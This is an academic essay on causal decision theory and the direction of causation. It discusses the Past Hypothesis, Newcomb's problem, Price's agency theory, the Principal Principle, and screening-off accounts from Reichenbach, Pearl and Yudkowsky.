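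Given the Past Hypothesis, half-melted ice almost certainly came from less melted ice, and a footprint from a foot. The theory includes no similar condition on the universe's final state, so the present contains detailed records of the past but not of the future.

Loewer uses the resulting probabilities to interpret counterfactuals. In the version that Heitmann prefers, the probability that B would have happened if A had happened is

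P(B | A and M)

where M is the actual macrostate at the branch point. The branch point is the time closest to A at which A and its opposite both had a real chance of happening. For Gretta it comes just before she decides about the egg. Suppose that she bought it yesterday. The macrostate at the branch point then includes the carton, a receipt and her memory of the shop. With the Past Hypothesis in place, these make it nearly certain that she went shopping, whether she cracks the egg or not. A cooked egg at 8:05 is likely if she cracks it and very unlikely if she doesn't.

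No miracles are necessary, because a single macrostate covers many microstates, and each choice follows lawfully from some of them. Elga's world with the slime in the pan gets almost no probability, because such a history is overwhelmingly unlikely to develop from a low-entropy beginning.

In *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, Ismael (2023) connects influence on the future with knowledge of the past. Someone who walks across a beach leaves footprints that last until the tide comes in. The footprints are future effects of her walk when she sets out, and records of it afterwards. On this account, the effects of an act are its future records, and we cannot affect the past for the same reason that we have no records of the future.

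One might object that Albert and Loewer get a difference between past and future only because they put one in, by fixing the state of the universe at one end. Ismael agrees that without the Past Hypothesis, an intervention's effects on the past would exactly mirror its effects on the future, but she answers that the low-entropy beginning is a fact about the world, not an assumption we choose to make. That seems right as far as it goes. We already need the hypothesis to explain why ice melts and why fossils are evidence of animals, so it was not invented to protect the temporal restriction. If the universe's only special condition were at the other end of time, the same reasoning would make causation run the other way.

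### How much influence on the past the theory allows

Defenders of the theory accept that some past facts depend on present acts. If the laws are deterministic and there are no miracles, a different choice now would have required a different microstate at every earlier time, although the large-scale past would have been the same. Nobody can make use of these microscopic differences in ordinary life, but philosophers have used bets about past states and laws to construct puzzles for CDT.

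The large-scale past may also vary over a short interval before the act. Events between the branch point and the act have to change enough to lead to the different act, and any other event in that interval may also depend on the act. According to Heitmann, this can happen when two events are very close together in time, or when the imagined change is drastic. Stopping Gretta from cracking an egg takes a moment's change of mind, but a different outcome to a world war would require changes to years of earlier history. He concludes that "causes always precede their effects" holds for the modest, local changes that people can actually make, but is not strictly true of every imaginable intervention.

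Mathias Frisch raised a harder problem. According to Ismael, he and Elga both described special conditions under which a past event would depend on a present act. Suppose someone tossed a coin long ago and no large-scale trace of the result survives, but there is a microscopic trace in a woman's brain. If the coin landed heads, she is 90% likely to raise her left hand now, and if it landed tails, she is 90% likely to raise her right. Given only the present macrostate, the probability of heads is 50%, but given that she also raises her left hand, it is 90%. So by Loewer's rule, how the coin landed depends on which hand she raises.

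Albert conceded that his theory implies backward causation under the right conditions, but argued that people could not use this sort of dependence to bring about past events. Ismael replied that the dependence disappears when the act is an intervention, because an intervention breaks the connection between the act and its earlier causes. If the woman lets a second coin decide which hand to raise, the trace in her brain no longer affects which hand she raises, so her raised hand is no longer a clue to how the first coin landed.

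This reply works only if an intervention removes the arrows that come from the past. Ismael points out that the formal framework doesn't require this, and that one could instead cut an event's ties with later variables. She argues that we still couldn't affect the past, because the present macrostate and the low-entropy beginning fix every past event that has left a large-scale record. But the coin toss left no such record. In such cases, her reply assumes that the arrow runs from the trace to the hand, and the theory was supposed to explain the direction of such arrows.

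### Causal graphs from the physics

Ismael's argument about recorded events can be stated in terms of screening off. Let M be the present macrostate and L the low-entropy beginning. For any past event E that has left a large-scale record, and any present act A,

P(E | A, M and L) ≈ P(E | M and L)

Together, M and L screen off the act from the past event. They do not screen it off from future events, so interventions can change the probabilities of those. (Hans Reichenbach also used screening off to find the direction of causation, but he looked for it in patterns among particular events.)

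Heitmann goes further and reconstructs whole causal graphs from Albert and Loewer's probabilities. His main example is a drug trial with 700 patients:

| | Recovered without the drug | Recovered with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| High blood pressure | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

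The drug seems to help patients overall but to harm them in each blood pressure group. If blood pressure affects who takes the drug, a doctor should use the figures for the separate groups and conclude that the drug is harmful. If the drug lowers blood pressure, the doctor should use the totals, because separating the groups hides one of the ways the drug works.

Heitmann treats one variable as a cause of another, regardless of which comes first, if intervening on the first would change the probability of the second. He calculates these probabilities with the branch-point rule, using the trial's frequencies as estimates of the chances. Take a patient who had low blood pressure, then took the drug and recovered. To test whether her blood pressure affected her taking the drug, we go back to a branch point before the blood pressure reading. From there, the chance of taking the drug is 270/357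 with low blood pressure and 80/343 with high, a difference of about 52 percentage points. To test for influence in the other direction, we start just before she decided whether to take the drug. The macrostate already contains records of her low blood pressure, so the probability that it was low is practically 1 whatever she decides, and the difference is zero.

The calculation therefore produces an arrow from blood pressure to the drug, but not the reverse. For this patient, the drug lowers the chance of recovery by about 6 percentage points. If she had taken the drug before the reading, the same method would have produced an arrow from the drug to blood pressure and a total benefit of about 5 percentage points. In both cases the arrows run forward in time, although the test for causation does not require this.

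He applies the method to Newcomb's problem too. He argues that if neither the choice nor the forecast causes the other, then since they are correlated, some earlier feature of the world must cause both and screen off one from the other. For example, suppose there are two equally common types of people. People of the first type each have a 99.5% chance of taking one box, and the predictor has a separate 99.5% chance of forecasting that they will. For the second type, both chances are 0.5%. Within each type the choice and the forecast are independent, but across both types the predictor is right about 99% of the time.

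This reconstruction uses macrostates throughout, and nothing at the microscopic level singles them out. Ismael therefore considers whether the direction of causation could be a product of how we happen to see the world. She answers that our noticing large-scale features is no accident. Gathering and using information takes energy, so any physical system that does so has to work in the direction of increasing entropy. She compares agents with the turbines in a dam, which turn the way they do because people built them to exploit the flow of water. The physicist Carlo Rovelli has conjectured that in a world as complex as ours, some other way of grouping microstates would reverse the direction. Ismael leaves open whether real agents could perceive the world that way.

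### What follows for causal decision theory

If this view is right, the temporal restriction is a reliable generalisation with possible exceptions, like the rule that heat flows from hot things to cold ones. An agent can use physics to work out which past events might depend on her act, rather than assuming that none do, and take this into account when she lists her dependency hypotheses.

In Newcomb's problem, physics normally supports taking both boxes. The contents of the opaque box are a large-scale record of yesterday's forecast, and once the macrostate includes them, the choice makes practically no difference to their probability. But the agent can no longer give backward causation a credence of exactly zero, so it matters whether her credence exceeds the threshold of about 0.1%. Her doubts about the theory add to that credence. Suppose she is 99% sure of Albert and Loewer's account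 and thinks that, if it is wrong, there is a 5% chance that her choice influences the forecast. Her credence in backward causation is then about 0.05%, and she should take both boxes. If she instead puts that chance at 20%, her credence is about 0.2%, and she should take only the opaque box.

Heitmann's result about the two boxes, that the choice does not cause the forecast, also requires that she still had a real chance of choosing either way after the forecast. A predictor who is right 99% of the time can meet this condition. But suppose that by the time of the forecast, the macrostate had already made it practically certain that she would take one box. Then the latest time at which both choices had a real chance was before the forecast. From that branch point, a forecast of one box is nearly certain if she takes one and very unlikely if she takes both. By Heitmann's test, her choice then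 causes the forecast, and CDT recommends taking one box.

Mackie's idea of fixity suggested the same conclusion, but here the conclusion is hard to accept in general. If a gene made chewing gum practically certain, and its absence made not chewing practically certain, the same test would count chewing as a cause of the gene. A two-boxer could reasonably respond by revising the definition of the branch point.

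The theory holds fixed the whole macrostate, including the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot see. Ismael notes that no real agent has full information about the macrostate, and distinguishes what an agent could in principle survey from what she has surveyed. Given only what she has surveyed, her choice is still strong evidence about the forecast. Lewis's formula leaves out that evidence by holding the contents fixed for every act. A one-boxer can accept all the physics and still ask why she should hold fixed a record that she cannot see.

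## The view that causation is defined by what an agent can bring about

The agency theory of causation defines causation in terms of choice. In "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993), Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that an event A causes a separate event B when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. If they are right, this definition explains why an agent who is deciding what to do should consult what causes what, rather than what is correlated with what.

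Menzies and Price compared causation with colour. On one familiar theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in normal conditions. This ties redness to human eyesight, but it does not imply that sunsets were colourless before there were people, because we apply our own standard of redness to the distant past. In the same way, their theory of causation allows causes in a world without agents. It also has to allow causes that nobody can control, such as the movements of continental plates that set off earthquakes. Menzies and Price argued that these cases resemble ones that people can control, and that we extend the concept of causation to them by analogy.

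An obvious objection is that the definition is circular, since "bringing about" is itself a causal expression. Menzies and Price replied that people can learn what it means from examples, as they learn "red", because everyone has experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, prefers to give up the definition and explain how creatures like us came to think in causal terms. Our ancestors had to be agents for this to happen, but they did not need a concept of agency, and a theorist can describe what they did in causal language without circularity. He concedes that the objection would succeed against anyone who used agency to say what causation is made of, since agency is itself a kind of causation.

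The newer reply seems to avoid the circularity. But explaining how people came to talk about causes may not settle who is right when they disagree about a new case, such as Newcomb's problem.

### Why causes usually come first

Nothing in the agency theory mentions dates. To explain why causes nonetheless tend to precede their effects, Price sorts the facts as they appear to someone who is deliberating:

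- things she can decide directly, such as whether to reach for a box
- things she can achieve indirectly by deciding those
- everything else, which she treats as fixed

An agent must treat as fixed whatever she knows or could find out before she chooses. She can't coherently think both that she already knows whether something is so and that it is still up to her, because she could then choose so as to make her knowledge false.

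People can find out a great deal about the past before they act, from memory and records, and much less about the future. So most of the past belongs in the fixed group, and future events are the ones that people can hope to bring about. This explains why causation usually points forward. But it is what an agent can know that puts an event in the fixed group, and not its date. If she had no way of learning about some past event until she had acted, that event could be among the things she brings about. (Dummett's dancing chief meets this condition once he stops trusting early reports of the hunt.)

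Price also imagines agents in a region of the universe where entropy increases in the opposite direction of time. They would remember what we call the future, plan for what we call the past, and regard what we call effects as causes. He compares this with the word "foreigner". Foreigners are real, but people on each side of a border use the word for those on the other side, and neither group is mistaken.

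James Woodward, who also connects causation with manipulation but thinks Menzies and Price made it too subjective, gives a more ordinary example. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't say that a stranger in a distant city caused the death by failing to bring some. Woodward accepts that this judgement depends partly on what we regard as a serious possibility. Price takes the example to show that causal judgements vary with what people treat as open to choice.

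Physics still contributes to this explanation by accounting for why we have records of the past and not of the future. But Price, in *The practical arrow*, argues that Ismael's account of why we cannot affect the past is incomplete because it leaves out the direction in which we deliberate. Price and Weslake (2009), in *The time-asymmetry of causation*, argue more generally that a theory of causal direction should help to explain why people act for the sake of future ends and not past ones. Fernandes, in *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, tries to meet a similar demand by matching causes to evidence. On this account, taking an umbrella causes someone to stay dry if her deciding to take it for that purpose gives adequate grounds for believing that she will stay dry.

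Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, responded to Price by distinguishing several ways in which a concept can depend on the people who use it. This distinction seems a useful caution here. Everyone who might actually play Newcomb's game remembers the past and plans for the future, so the possibility of reversed agents gives the player no reason to take one box. The claim about what she could know matters more, and it could support either choice. The money is already in the box or not, and Edmonds's friend behind the glass could tell her which. If she could therefore find out the contents in principle, they belong in the fixed group and she should take both boxes. Price's case for taking one box requires that she cannot find out until she has chosen.

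### The Principal Principle

Price's main argument starts from what Lewis wrote about chance. In 1980, Lewis proposed a rule connecting objective chances with credences, which are an agent's degrees of confidence. He called it the Principal Principle:

C(A | X & E) = x

Here X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x. E is any further evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" at that time, and C is a reasonable person's credence before she has any evidence. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident that it will land heads, and learning how it landed last week should not change this.

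Evidence is inadmissible if it gives information about the outcome itself, as a reliable crystal ball would. Suppose the ball shows a fair coin landing tails on the next toss. The chance of tails is still 50%, but Lewis thought the agent should rely on the ball. He called it an "obvious blunder" to give heads a credence of one half if you know that the coin is fair and will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. So he let knowledge of chances guide credence in normal cases and better evidence override it in strange ones.

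In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) argues that Lewis should have taken the same attitude to causation. He supports this with a bet in which Lewis's caveat about crystal balls conflicts with his version of CDT.

### A bet on a fair coin

God offers an agent a free bet on the toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
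| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Satan, who has a crystal ball, then truthfully tells her that on the future occasions when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. On other occasions it lands tails about half the time. If she ignores Satan and uses the chances, the expected values are

- heads: 0.5 × $100 = $50
- tails: 0.5 × $50 = $25

If she uses what Satan told her, they are

- heads: 0.01 × $100 = $1
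- tails: 0.99 × $50 = $49.50

Lewis's policy on inadmissible evidence favours tails. If she has to bet, CDT can also recommend tails, because she is then 99% confident that the coin will land tails.

Now let her decline to bet, which pays nothing. Satan's news tells her what to expect if she bets, but Lewis's formula weights each dependency hypothesis by her unconditional credence in it. Price treats "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" as the two hypotheses, and says that the only unconditional probability available for each is 50%. CDT then recommends heads. That leaves Lewis with three possible policies, and Price finds a problem with each:

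| If she must bet | If she may decline | Problem for Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Ignores the crystal ball in the first game |
| Tails | Heads | Changes the choice because of an option nobody would want |
| Tails | Tails | Conflicts with CDT in the second game |

The figure of 50% in the second game is open to question. Let b be the agent's credence that she will bet. Her unconditional credence in heads should then be

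P(heads) = 0.01 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b)

With these prizes, betting on heads has the higher expected value only if P(heads) is above one third, which requires b to be below about 34%. But the bet is free, so she should be nearly certain she will accept it. If b is 95%, her credence in heads is about 3.5%, and CDT recommends tails in both games.

Price can answer with his view that someone who is still deliberating has no credence about what she will choose. But if she has no value for b, it isn't clear that her credence in heads should be 50% rather than undefined. The bet is still awkward for CDT, because CDT's advice about which way to bet depends on how likely she thinks she is to bet at all.

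Lewis's official treatment of chancy cases doesn't remove the difficulty. It uses a single dependency hypothesis here, that the coin is fair whatever she does, and her credence in it is 100%. The expected value of betting on tails, given a fair coin, must then be calculated from either the chances or Satan's figures. Using the chances leaves out the crystal ball, and using Satan's figures makes the value of the act depend on the news it brings.

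Lewis set such cases aside when he presented his theory in 1981, excluding any agent who thinks she may have foreknowledge of chance events. He wrote that he had "no firm views" about these cases and found them much more problematic than Newcomb's problem. Price objects that Newcomb's problem is extraordinary too, and asks why we should trust CDT there if it gives no advice in cases of foreknowledge.

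### The coin and the two boxes

Another of Price's games has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box, to be opened tomorrow, either alone or with $1,000. Someone will toss a fair coin at midnight. The box will contain $1,000,000 if the coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. Satan reports that the coin lands tails in 99% of future cases in which people take only the opaque box, and heads in 99% of cases in which they take both.

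In this game the coin is tossed after the choice, so the temporal restriction does not rule out the choice as a cause of the result. People will still deny that the choice causes the result, because the coin is fair and no process seems to connect the two. A two-boxer who takes the same view of both games therefore can't defend that view by appealing only to the order of events.

A causal theorist can distinguish the box game from the original bet. If an agent bets on tails and wins, she would have won nothing by betting on heads. But if she takes only one box and finds the million, two-boxers will say that taking both would have given her $1,000 more. The causal decision theorist James Joyce concludes that such a person "made an irrational choice that cost her $1,000". So a causal theorist could follow the crystal ball in the bet and still take both boxes.

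Price challenges this by extending an idea of the philosopher Ned Hall. Hall thinks no evidence is inadmissible. On his view, chances always correctly measure how much one claim supports another, so if Satan's news is good evidence, the chances must reflect it. The chance of tails given that she takes one box is then about 99%. By taking one box she makes tails much more likely, and we normally regard making something more likely as a way of causing it.

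Price proposes a parallel account of causation. B depends causally on A if an expert adviser would use

P(B | A) ≠ P(B)

when working out, for the agent, the value of bringing about A. He calls this EviCausalism. It implies that if the agent's choice really is evidence about the box from her own point of view, then her choice influences what is in the box. The one-boxer can also reject Joyce's counterfactual. In her opinion, if she had taken both boxes, she would have found the opaque one empty.

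### Price and Liu's dilemma

Price and Liu turn this idea into a general challenge for causal decision theorists who take both boxes. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. If declining the $1,000 causes the million to be there, CDT recommends taking one box, as EDT does.
2. Whether declining it has this effect is open to dispute, because the unusual correlation puts pressure on the ordinary idea of a cause.
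3. CDT cannot settle the dispute, since it needs causal beliefs before it can recommend anything. The two-boxer must therefore have some other test of what counts as a cause.
4. Either the test is whether it would be rational to do A in order to get B, or it is something else, such as whether A comes before B.
5. If it is something else, there could be reliable correlations that fail the test but still seem worth acting on. The two-boxer then has to explain why a rational agent should ignore them.
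6. If it is rationality, she has to know whether taking one box is rational before she can say what it causes. She can't use CDT to find out, and the only account of rationality left is the evidential one.

Someone who accepts the sixth step can still use the word "cause" in two ways. If she says that taking one box causes the million to be there, CDT and EDT give the same advice. If she keeps the ordinary use, she has to allow exceptions to CDT, in which EDT gives the right advice. Dummett kept the ordinary use in 1954, when he wrote of "quasi-causation", and switched to the other in 1964 without changing his mind about what to do. Price and Liu compare this with Lewis and Hall, who describe the chances differently when there is a crystal ball but would place the same bets.

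The arithmetic in the opening section supports the first step. A two-boxer might object to the second by insisting that Newcomb's problem, by stipulation, involves no unusual causation. Price and Liu answer that this stipulation uses the two-boxer's own test for causation, so she still has to explain why that test should guide her choice.

The last step is easier to resist. Price and Liu say only that the remaining account of rationality is "presumably" the evidential one. A two-boxer might accept the advice of the friend behind the glass to take both boxes, and conclude directly that this is rational. If she then used rational choice as her test for causation, she would find that her choice doesn't cause the million to be there. Price and Liu could reply that the friend's advice is good only if the contents don't depend on the choice, which is in dispute. But so is the one-boxer's judgement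 about what is rational. Tying causation to rational choice therefore isn't enough to support taking one box.

### Does the view turn mere evidence into causes?

The chewing-gum case seems to show that the agency view allows too many causes. If an act causes whatever it is good evidence for, chewing gum should cause people to carry the gene. Price discusses the same problem with a gene that leads to both smoking and cancer, and agrees that it is absurd to say people can give themselves better genes by not smoking. He answers that for someone deciding whether to smoke, the decision is not evidence about her genes, because she could in principle learn whether she has the gene and then choose either way.

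He also offers a practical test, which is to let a random device decide who smokes, like the coin toss that would break the link between gum and gene. The apparent benefit of not smoking then disappears. For chewing gum, the same test leaves only the small protection that gum provides, so both rules recommend chewing.

Now apply the test to the two boxes. If the predictor is a seer who foresees even the result of the random device, people assigned to one box will still nearly always find the million. Price recommends one box in that case. But suppose that the predictor studies people's characters and can do no better than chance when a device chooses for them. If half the forecasts are for one box, the average payoffs are

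- one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Price accepts that taking both boxes is then the right choice. His view therefore recommends taking one box only if the predictor has something like second sight, which is less believable. The test isn't available in Nozick's original story, because the predictor penalises anyone who chooses at random.

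Price and Liu instead test whether people who act on a correlation to get the good outcome do better. People who give up smoking to avoid the cancer gene have the gene as often as smokers do, so they gain nothing. But people who take one box to become rich do become rich, even if the predictor relies only on their characters.

The two tests agree about smoking and about the seer, but disagree about a predictor who reads character. Price argues that a random choice is a special case of deliberation, so any correlation that survives deliberation should also survive random assignment. A character-reading predictor looks like a counterexample, because it can foresee where someone's reasoning will lead but not the result of a coin toss. Supporters of the agency view need to decide which test correctly identifies what an agent can bring about, because their advice about the most realistic version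 of Newcomb's problem depends on it.

### Why objective causation might matter

Causal theorists who reject the agency view have to answer the fifth step of the dilemma. Nancy Cartwright gave the best-known answer in 1979, arguing that we need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones because some correlations are useless to an agent. For example, however strongly gum is correlated with the gene, avoiding gum is a poor way to avoid the gene because gum doesn't cause it.

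Price and Liu reply that causal laws can explain why a strategy is effective only if we can recognise effective strategies without already knowing the causal facts. We can do this in the gum case by comparing how people fare. But the same comparison among players in Newcomb's problem makes taking one box look like the effective strategy.

A two-boxer will object that an agent should instead ask what she herself would have received if she had chosen differently. Dummett described such an exchange in 1986, using a game in which two boxes contain either £10 each or £1,000 each. Smith opens both boxes, gets £20, and says that he would have got only £10 by opening one. Jones answers that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist who filled the boxes would have put £1,000 in each. Dummett thought that Smith's claim probably fitted ordinary usage better, but that this did not make Jones's choice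 foolish. Price and Liu think he should have pressed Jones's answer. If the two players disagree about causation, they will also disagree about what would have happened, so appealing to the counterfactual cannot settle their disagreement.

Lewis told his opponents not to call anything "chance" unless they could show how knowledge of it could constrain rational credence, and Price makes a similar demand about causation. Price and Liu compare two-boxers with someone who sees in a reliable crystal ball that a fair coin will land tails, but still accepts an even bet on heads because the chance of heads is 50%. When she loses, she says that the prizes were reserved for the irrational.

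The comparison is less damaging to two-boxing than it looks. The person who ignores the ball and bets on heads accepts that she would have won by betting on tails, but a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty thinks she would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box. A two-boxer can therefore reject the stubborn bet on heads and still take both boxes.

She can also ask Price why evidence should guide choice. Lewis explained that credences guide action because a state of mind that didn't do so would not count as a credence. This helps to explain why people act on their credences, but it doesn't settle which credences they should use. EDT uses credences in outcomes given each act, and CDT uses credences in dependency hypotheses. Price and Liu allow for this by describing, in terms neutral between the two rules, an agent who behaves as if outcomes depended to some degree on her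 acts. EDT and CDT differ over which beliefs should govern that behaviour, so defenders of both must justify their choice.

A two-boxer who requires causes to precede their effects has the weakest reply to the dilemma, because an event's date doesn't explain why it should be irrelevant to her choice. She would do better to adopt Price's random test, which at least measures what happens when acts are separated from their usual sources. The test supports two-boxing against a predictor who relies on character. But it would also count her choice as a cause of an earlier forecast if the predictor could foresee random choices, so she would have to give up the temporal restriction to adopt it.

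## Defining the direction of causation by screening off

Price's random test requires someone to intervene and see what changes. Researchers often have only records of what happened, but the probabilities in those records can sometimes show which way the arrows of a causal graph run, even if the records are undated. Some philosophers want to build this into a theory of what causation is. Papineau (1978), for example, sought an analysis that explains the direction of causation without mentioning time. If such an analysis succeeds, the meaning of "cause" doesn't require causes to come before their effects, and we have to find out by observation whether they do.

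### Reichenbach's fork

In his unfinished book *The Direction of Time*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to define earlier and later in terms of probabilities. He relied on his Principle of the Common Cause, according to which, if two events happen together more often than expected by chance, either one causes the other or something else causes both.

Suppose that two people often eat fish at the same restaurant on the same nights. On one night in ten the fish is bad, and each diner then has an 80% chance of falling ill. On other nights each has a 10% chance. Each diner falls ill after 17% of these meals, so if their illnesses were unrelated, both would fall ill after about 2.9% of them. Both actually fall ill after 7.3%. But for anyone who knows whether the fish was bad, learning that one diner is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

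Reichenbach called this pattern a conjunctive fork. If A and B are the two illnesses and C is the bad fish, the conditions are

P(A & B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A & B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two equations mean that C screens off A from B, and the inequalities mean that C makes each of them more likely. Together, these conditions imply that A and B coincide more often than they would by chance. None of the conditions includes a variable for time.

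Reichenbach thought that a common effect of A and B usually satisfies these conditions too, so he looked for a difference between the two sides of the fork. If C satisfies the conditions and no event on the other side does, the fork is open there, and C is earlier than A and B. This definition would fail if a common effect could form a fork with no common cause on the other side. He excluded that possibility by appealing to thermodynamics, since the later event would then be a "final cause" that explained the earlier coincidence.

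Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds that Reichenbach used "screening off" in two senses. Sometimes he required A and B to be independent only for particular values of the variables, such as when C occurs, and sometimes for all values. Using the stricter sense, which is now standard, Glymour proves that a common effect E cannot screen off two independent causes from each other if E simply happens or doesn't. Let a be the probability of B when E happens, and b its probability when E does not. If E screened off A from B, the probability of B would be

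a × P(E) + b × P(not E)

before we learned about A, and

a × P(E | A) + b × P(not E | A)

after we learned that A had happened. Since A and B are independent, these must be equal. That requires either a = b, in which case B is unrelated to E, or P(E | A) = P(E), in which case A is unrelated to E. But both were supposed to be causes of E that are correlated with it.

The proof is less damaging than it may seem, because Reichenbach allowed forks with a common effect only where A and B also had a common cause. A and B are then already correlated, so the proof doesn't apply. Even so, the common effect screens them off only if its probabilities have exactly the right values, so he was wrong to say that it usually does.

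Reichenbach's ban on final causes is a more serious weakness. Glymour calls it a "No Fatalism" principle, because it forbids explaining a correlation between earlier events by a later one. As he reads it, the principle implies that two events can't both cause a third unless they have a common cause. He allows that the Big Bang might be a common cause of everything, but thinks the principle is useless for ordinary inference. The principle also comes close to assuming the temporal restriction. Reichenbach could defend it only with thermodynamics, and then physics, not the pattern of probabilities, would supply the direction of causation.

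Glymour concludes that Reichenbach had things almost backwards. Common effects, and not common causes, are what can reveal the order of causation.

### Common causes and common effects

In his 2008 essay "Timeless Causality", Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two children, Alpha and Betty, who may each independently decide to throw a rock through a window when their parents are out of town. If we know that the parents are away, hearing that Alpha didn't throw a rock doesn't help us guess whether Betty did. But if we also know that the window is broken, hearing that Alpha didn't do it makes us suspect Betty. The parents' absence is a common cause, and it screens off one child's act from the other's. The broken window is a common effect, and learning about it creates a correlation between two independent acts.

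A small calculation shows how screening off can reveal a direction of causation. Let L be a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. M1 and M2 each copy L correctly with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. Let R = M1 + M2.

| What we know already | Probability that M2 = 1 | The same after learning that M1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| L = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

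M1 and M2 are correlated because they copy the same bit, L. Once we know L, we are uncertain only about whether each copy contains an error, and an error in one is no evidence about the other. If we instead know that R is 1, we know that exactly one copy is 1, so learning that M1 is 1 proves that M2 is 0.

Now suppose we have a long list of these values without dates, and we know only that the arrows run either from L through M1 and M2 to R, or the opposite way. If they started at R, then R would be the common cause of M1 and M2 and would screen them off from each other. In the list, L screens them off and R doesn't, so we can infer that the arrows run from L to R without knowing when anything happened.

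### What Pearl calls statistical time

Pearl (2013), in *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, traces the systematic version of this method to the mid-1980s, when researchers worked out how graphs relate to patterns of probabilistic dependence. Suppose each variable in a causal graph depends on its parents and on its own random influences, and these influences are independent of one another. Then the parents of any variable screen it off from everything except its own effects. So every causal graph implies a list of independences that should hold in the data.

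To discover causes, we have to infer the graph from the list instead. This requires another assumption, which statisticians call faithfulness, that every independence in the data comes from the arrangement of the arrows rather than from a numerical coincidence.

More than one graph may still fit. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time*, a post on a web forum, explains that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same "immoralities". Two graphs have the same skeleton if the same pairs of nodes are joined, whichever way the arrows point. An immorality is a place where two arrows point into the same node and no arrow joins the two parents. A procedure that Thomas Verma and Pearl published in 1990 finds the immoralities first, then fixes the direction of any other arrow that would create a loop or a new immorality if it pointed the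 other way.

In the example of the bits above, suppose R is instead a record of the sum that occasionally contains an error. (Exact sums cause trouble, for a reason explained below.) M1 → R ← M2 is an immorality, so the probabilities fix both arrows. They don't fix the arrows at L, which might be the common cause of M1 and M2 or an intermediate step, with M1 causing L and L causing M2. They only rule out M1 and M2 both causing L. We could say more in the previous example because we knew in advance that the arrows all ran the same way.

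Pearl calls an order of the variables a statistical time if it agrees with at least one of the simplest causal graphs that fit the probabilities. In this example, "L, M1, M2, R" and "M1, L, M2, R" are both statistical times. L's position differs between them, but R comes last in every statistical time for these bits.

The definition does not guarantee that statistical time will match physical time. Pearl conjectures, in a passage quoted in *why do minimal bayes nets often correspond to causal models*, that in most natural phenomena physical time agrees with at least one statistical time. On this view, the temporal restriction would be a generalisation from experience that might have exceptions.

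The post that quotes Pearl's conjecture also raises the question of why arrows inferred from independences should have anything to do with causation. For Pearl, a causal arrow represents what would happen if someone intervened, but a list of independences doesn't describe any interventions. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time* gives part of an answer. If we start with a working causal mechanism and then forget everything about interventions, the independences remain as its "shadow". But inferring the mechanism from the independences requires the faithfulness assumption.

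This matters for CDT, which depends on what an act would bring about. Someone who uses statistical time only to detect causes can assume faithfulness while accepting that it sometimes fails, but someone who uses it to define causation can't, because on that view there is no further causal fact for the inference to get wrong. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* takes the definitional approach and proposes that time is the statistical order. A commenter on the post doubts that the correlations in our universe are enough to recover its familiar causal structure. Pearl regards the arrows as more fundamental than the correlations they produce, so he is not offering such a definition.

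### The rule in "Timeless Causality"

Yudkowsky uses the contrast between common causes and common effects to find the direction of a whole series of events. Imagine two quantities, 1 and 2, measured again and again, with the results laid out along a track. We don't know which end of the track came first. Take any three neighbouring positions and call them left, middle and right, so that L1 and L2 are the two values on the left, and so on. Causation flows from left to right if

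P(M2 | L1 & L2 & M1) = P(M2 | L1 & L2)

but

P(M2 | R1 & R2 & M1) ≠ P(M2 | R1 & R2)

The left-hand values screen off the two middle values from each other, as common causes do. The right-hand values don't, as we expect of common effects. If the right-hand values screen off the middle values from each other and the left-hand values don't, causation flows from right to left.

The rule assumes that each pair of values produces the next value of each quantity separately, by a partly random process. Yudkowsky points out that it fails if the process is deterministic in both directions, so that each state of the world has only one possible successor and one possible predecessor. Any complete state then determines every other state, so once we know the values on either side, we learn nothing more about M2 from M1.

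Yudkowsky offers a less formal argument for that case. Suppose that humanity sends colonists to distant clusters of galaxies, and the expansion of the universe then carries the colonies so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them again. Nobody would be surprised to find people speaking English in both places. But we would be astonished to meet a ship full of English-speaking humans from a planet so remote that no signal from any shared source could have reached both it and the Earth. Distant regions are often alike if they share a past, but not if they share only a future. Yudkowsky admits that calling this meeting surprising brings probabilities back in, and that he doesn't know how to state the argument for deterministic laws without them.

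### Patterns that leave the direction open or mislead

Suppose we observe only M1, L and M2, and find that L screens off M1 from M2. Three graphs would explain this:

- a chain, M1 → L → M2
- the reversed chain, M1 ← L ← M2
- a fork, M1 ← L → M2

If each arrow stands for copying with 90% accuracy and the starting bit is fair, the three graphs imply the same probabilities, so no amount of data on these variables could tell them apart. For example, each implies that all three bits are 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. *Statistical Time or Timeless Causality* (Kehrenberg 2022) uses pairs of graphs like these to show that an arrow in a network of probabilities doesn't automatically stand for a cause. Observing more variables can help, since one of them may form an immorality with those we already have. Glymour adds that newer methods can sometimes find the direction of causation between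 just two variables, given extra assumptions about how the random influences work.

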